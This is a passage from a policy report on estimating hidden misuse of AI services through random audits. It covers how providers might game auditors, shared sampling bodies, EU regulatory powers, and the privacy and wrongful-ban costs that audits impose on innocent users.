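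| What the company does | Auditor checks every third report | Same, but also rejects reports based on fewer than 500 cases | Auditor checks every fourth report, then all of them after a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates by five points in every report | Caught in round 3 | Caught in round 3 | Caught in round 5 |
| Exaggerates and cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 | Never caught | Caught in round 3 | Never caught |
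| Exaggerates only when it knows the auditor won't check | Never caught | Never caught | Never caught |

Secret audit dates should defeat the strategy in the last row. The minimum sample size works against the second strategy, but it would also penalise an honest company with only a few cases to report.

Misuse rates are far below 50%, so an auditor of AI providers would need a much larger minimum sample. Suppose the true rate is 0.6% and the provider reports 0.3%. With a sample of 1,000 accounts, the formula allows a difference of 0.34 points, so the auditor has no grounds to object. With 10,000 accounts, it allows only 0.11 points, so the auditor can challenge the report.

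Another strategy is for the company to calculate five plausible versions of its figure and publish the most flattering one. If each version varies by about four points by chance, the best of the five is on average about 4.5 points too favourable. This is probably the most realistic danger for figures on AI misuse, because a provider can define a violation, an account and a period in many defensible ways. The provider could remove the temptation by publishing its definitions before it draws the sample.

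The simulation shows how a company could fool an auditor, but not how often real companies do. Burnat and Davidson chose its settings to match published statistics on content moderation in Europe. Their simulated companies follow fixed strategies, whereas a real company could change its strategy after an audit caught it.

### A body that samples several providers

A shared body could use the same rule and the same reviewers for every member, so a provider would no longer look worse merely for having better reviewers. It could also detect misuse that moves between services. Suppose provider A has 1,000 violators and provider B has 500. After A announces random audits, its total falls to 600 and B's rises to 800. A would report a 40% drop in misuse, while the shared body would find that the combined total had fallen only about 7%, from 1,500 to 1,400.

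To tell whether the same people had moved, the body would have to match customers across competing companies. Providers could all scramble payment-card details the same way, so that the body could match two accounts without seeing the card number. Even then, it would hold a record of which accounts belong to the same person, which hackers and governments might want. Matching would also fail for anyone who used different cards with different providers.

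Membership is a harder problem, because a provider with a lot of misuse has the most to lose by joining, and a voluntary body can't make it join. The body also couldn't sample the use of open-weight models that people run on their own computers. If violators moved to non-member providers or to open-weight models, the members' combined total would fall even though overall misuse had not.

### What a regulator could demand

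A regulator with the right powers could require every large provider to take part, and could publish results that a provider would prefer to withhold. A partial precedent in American tax shows that an outside body can publish when the agency doesn't, but still depends on the agency for data. In September 2026, with the IRS estimate about a year late, GAO published its own estimate of tax fraud. But GAO built it largely from IRS data, and expressed it as a share of the tax owed in 2022 because the IRS had no newer estimate of that total.

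The main objection to this option is that it could give the state access to people's private conversations with AI models. A regulator may also come under political pressure, since a government that can delay an awkward tax estimate can presumably do the same with a misuse estimate.

European law comes fairly close to providing the necessary powers, but the duties Burnat and Davidson set out do not include estimating undetected misuse. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep monitoring how the systems behave after release. A general chatbot doesn't normally count as high-risk, and the duty concerns the system's behaviour more than its users'. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to report on content moderation every six months, assess the risks their services create, and undergo an independent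 audit every year. Moderation reports mostly cover what a company caught, so they have the same weakness as a count of bans. The DSA also covers only part of what an AI provider does. Anthropic, for example, publishes DSA reports only on certain features of Claude.ai.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use broader powers over general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and other information to check whether a provider is following the AI Act, and it can evaluate the models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks to the public, so the Commission could plausibly ask for misuse figures that a provider already has. It is much less clear that the Commission could order a provider to audit a random sample of its users.

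### The cost to people who did nothing wrong

Most people in a random audit are innocent, and the rarer the violation, the more innocent people are audited for each violator. In the earlier example, reviewers audited 152,000 accounts and found 450 violators, so they would have examined about 337 other accounts for each one.

Tax audits burden honest people differently from reviews of AI conversations. About 45% of the small companies in Britain's random audits had not understated their tax, as far as the auditors could tell, but they still had to produce their records and perhaps pay an accountant. They knew about the audit, though, and could answer questions. An AI user would lose no time, but a stranger might have read months of their conversations about an illness or a divorce. The user would probably never find out, and so couldn't correct a reviewer's misunderstanding.

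Publishing only aggregate results protects users fairly well from outsiders. Before releasing its pilot data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users, and they could not identify any. But an account audit requires a person or model to read one user's conversations over a long period. Anthropic's privacy analysis relies partly on each study drawing a fresh random sample, and the company says it would reconsider that part of the analysis if it supported research that followed users over time.

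Having an AI model do the first reading would limit the intrusion on users' privacy, especially if the model ran on the provider's own systems and outsiders received only counts. But the estimate would be more reliable if people read more accounts, so the provider can't maximise both privacy and accuracy.

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. An audit could include these conversations if a model labelled each one before deletion and kept only a running count. But nobody could later check the labels or run a better classifier on the same conversations, and some customers would reasonably see the labelling as a breach of the agreement. The alternative is to leave these conversations out and state clearly that the estimate doesn't cover them.

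An innocent person could also lose their account because of a mistaken finding. Anthropic already overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and a random audit would put at risk people whom no classifier had flagged. The provider could promise not to ban anyone because of the audit, which would also give users less reason to hide from it, but it would then have to leave scammers it had identified free to find more victims. A better compromise is to let users respond before they are banned, unless waiting would endanger someone.
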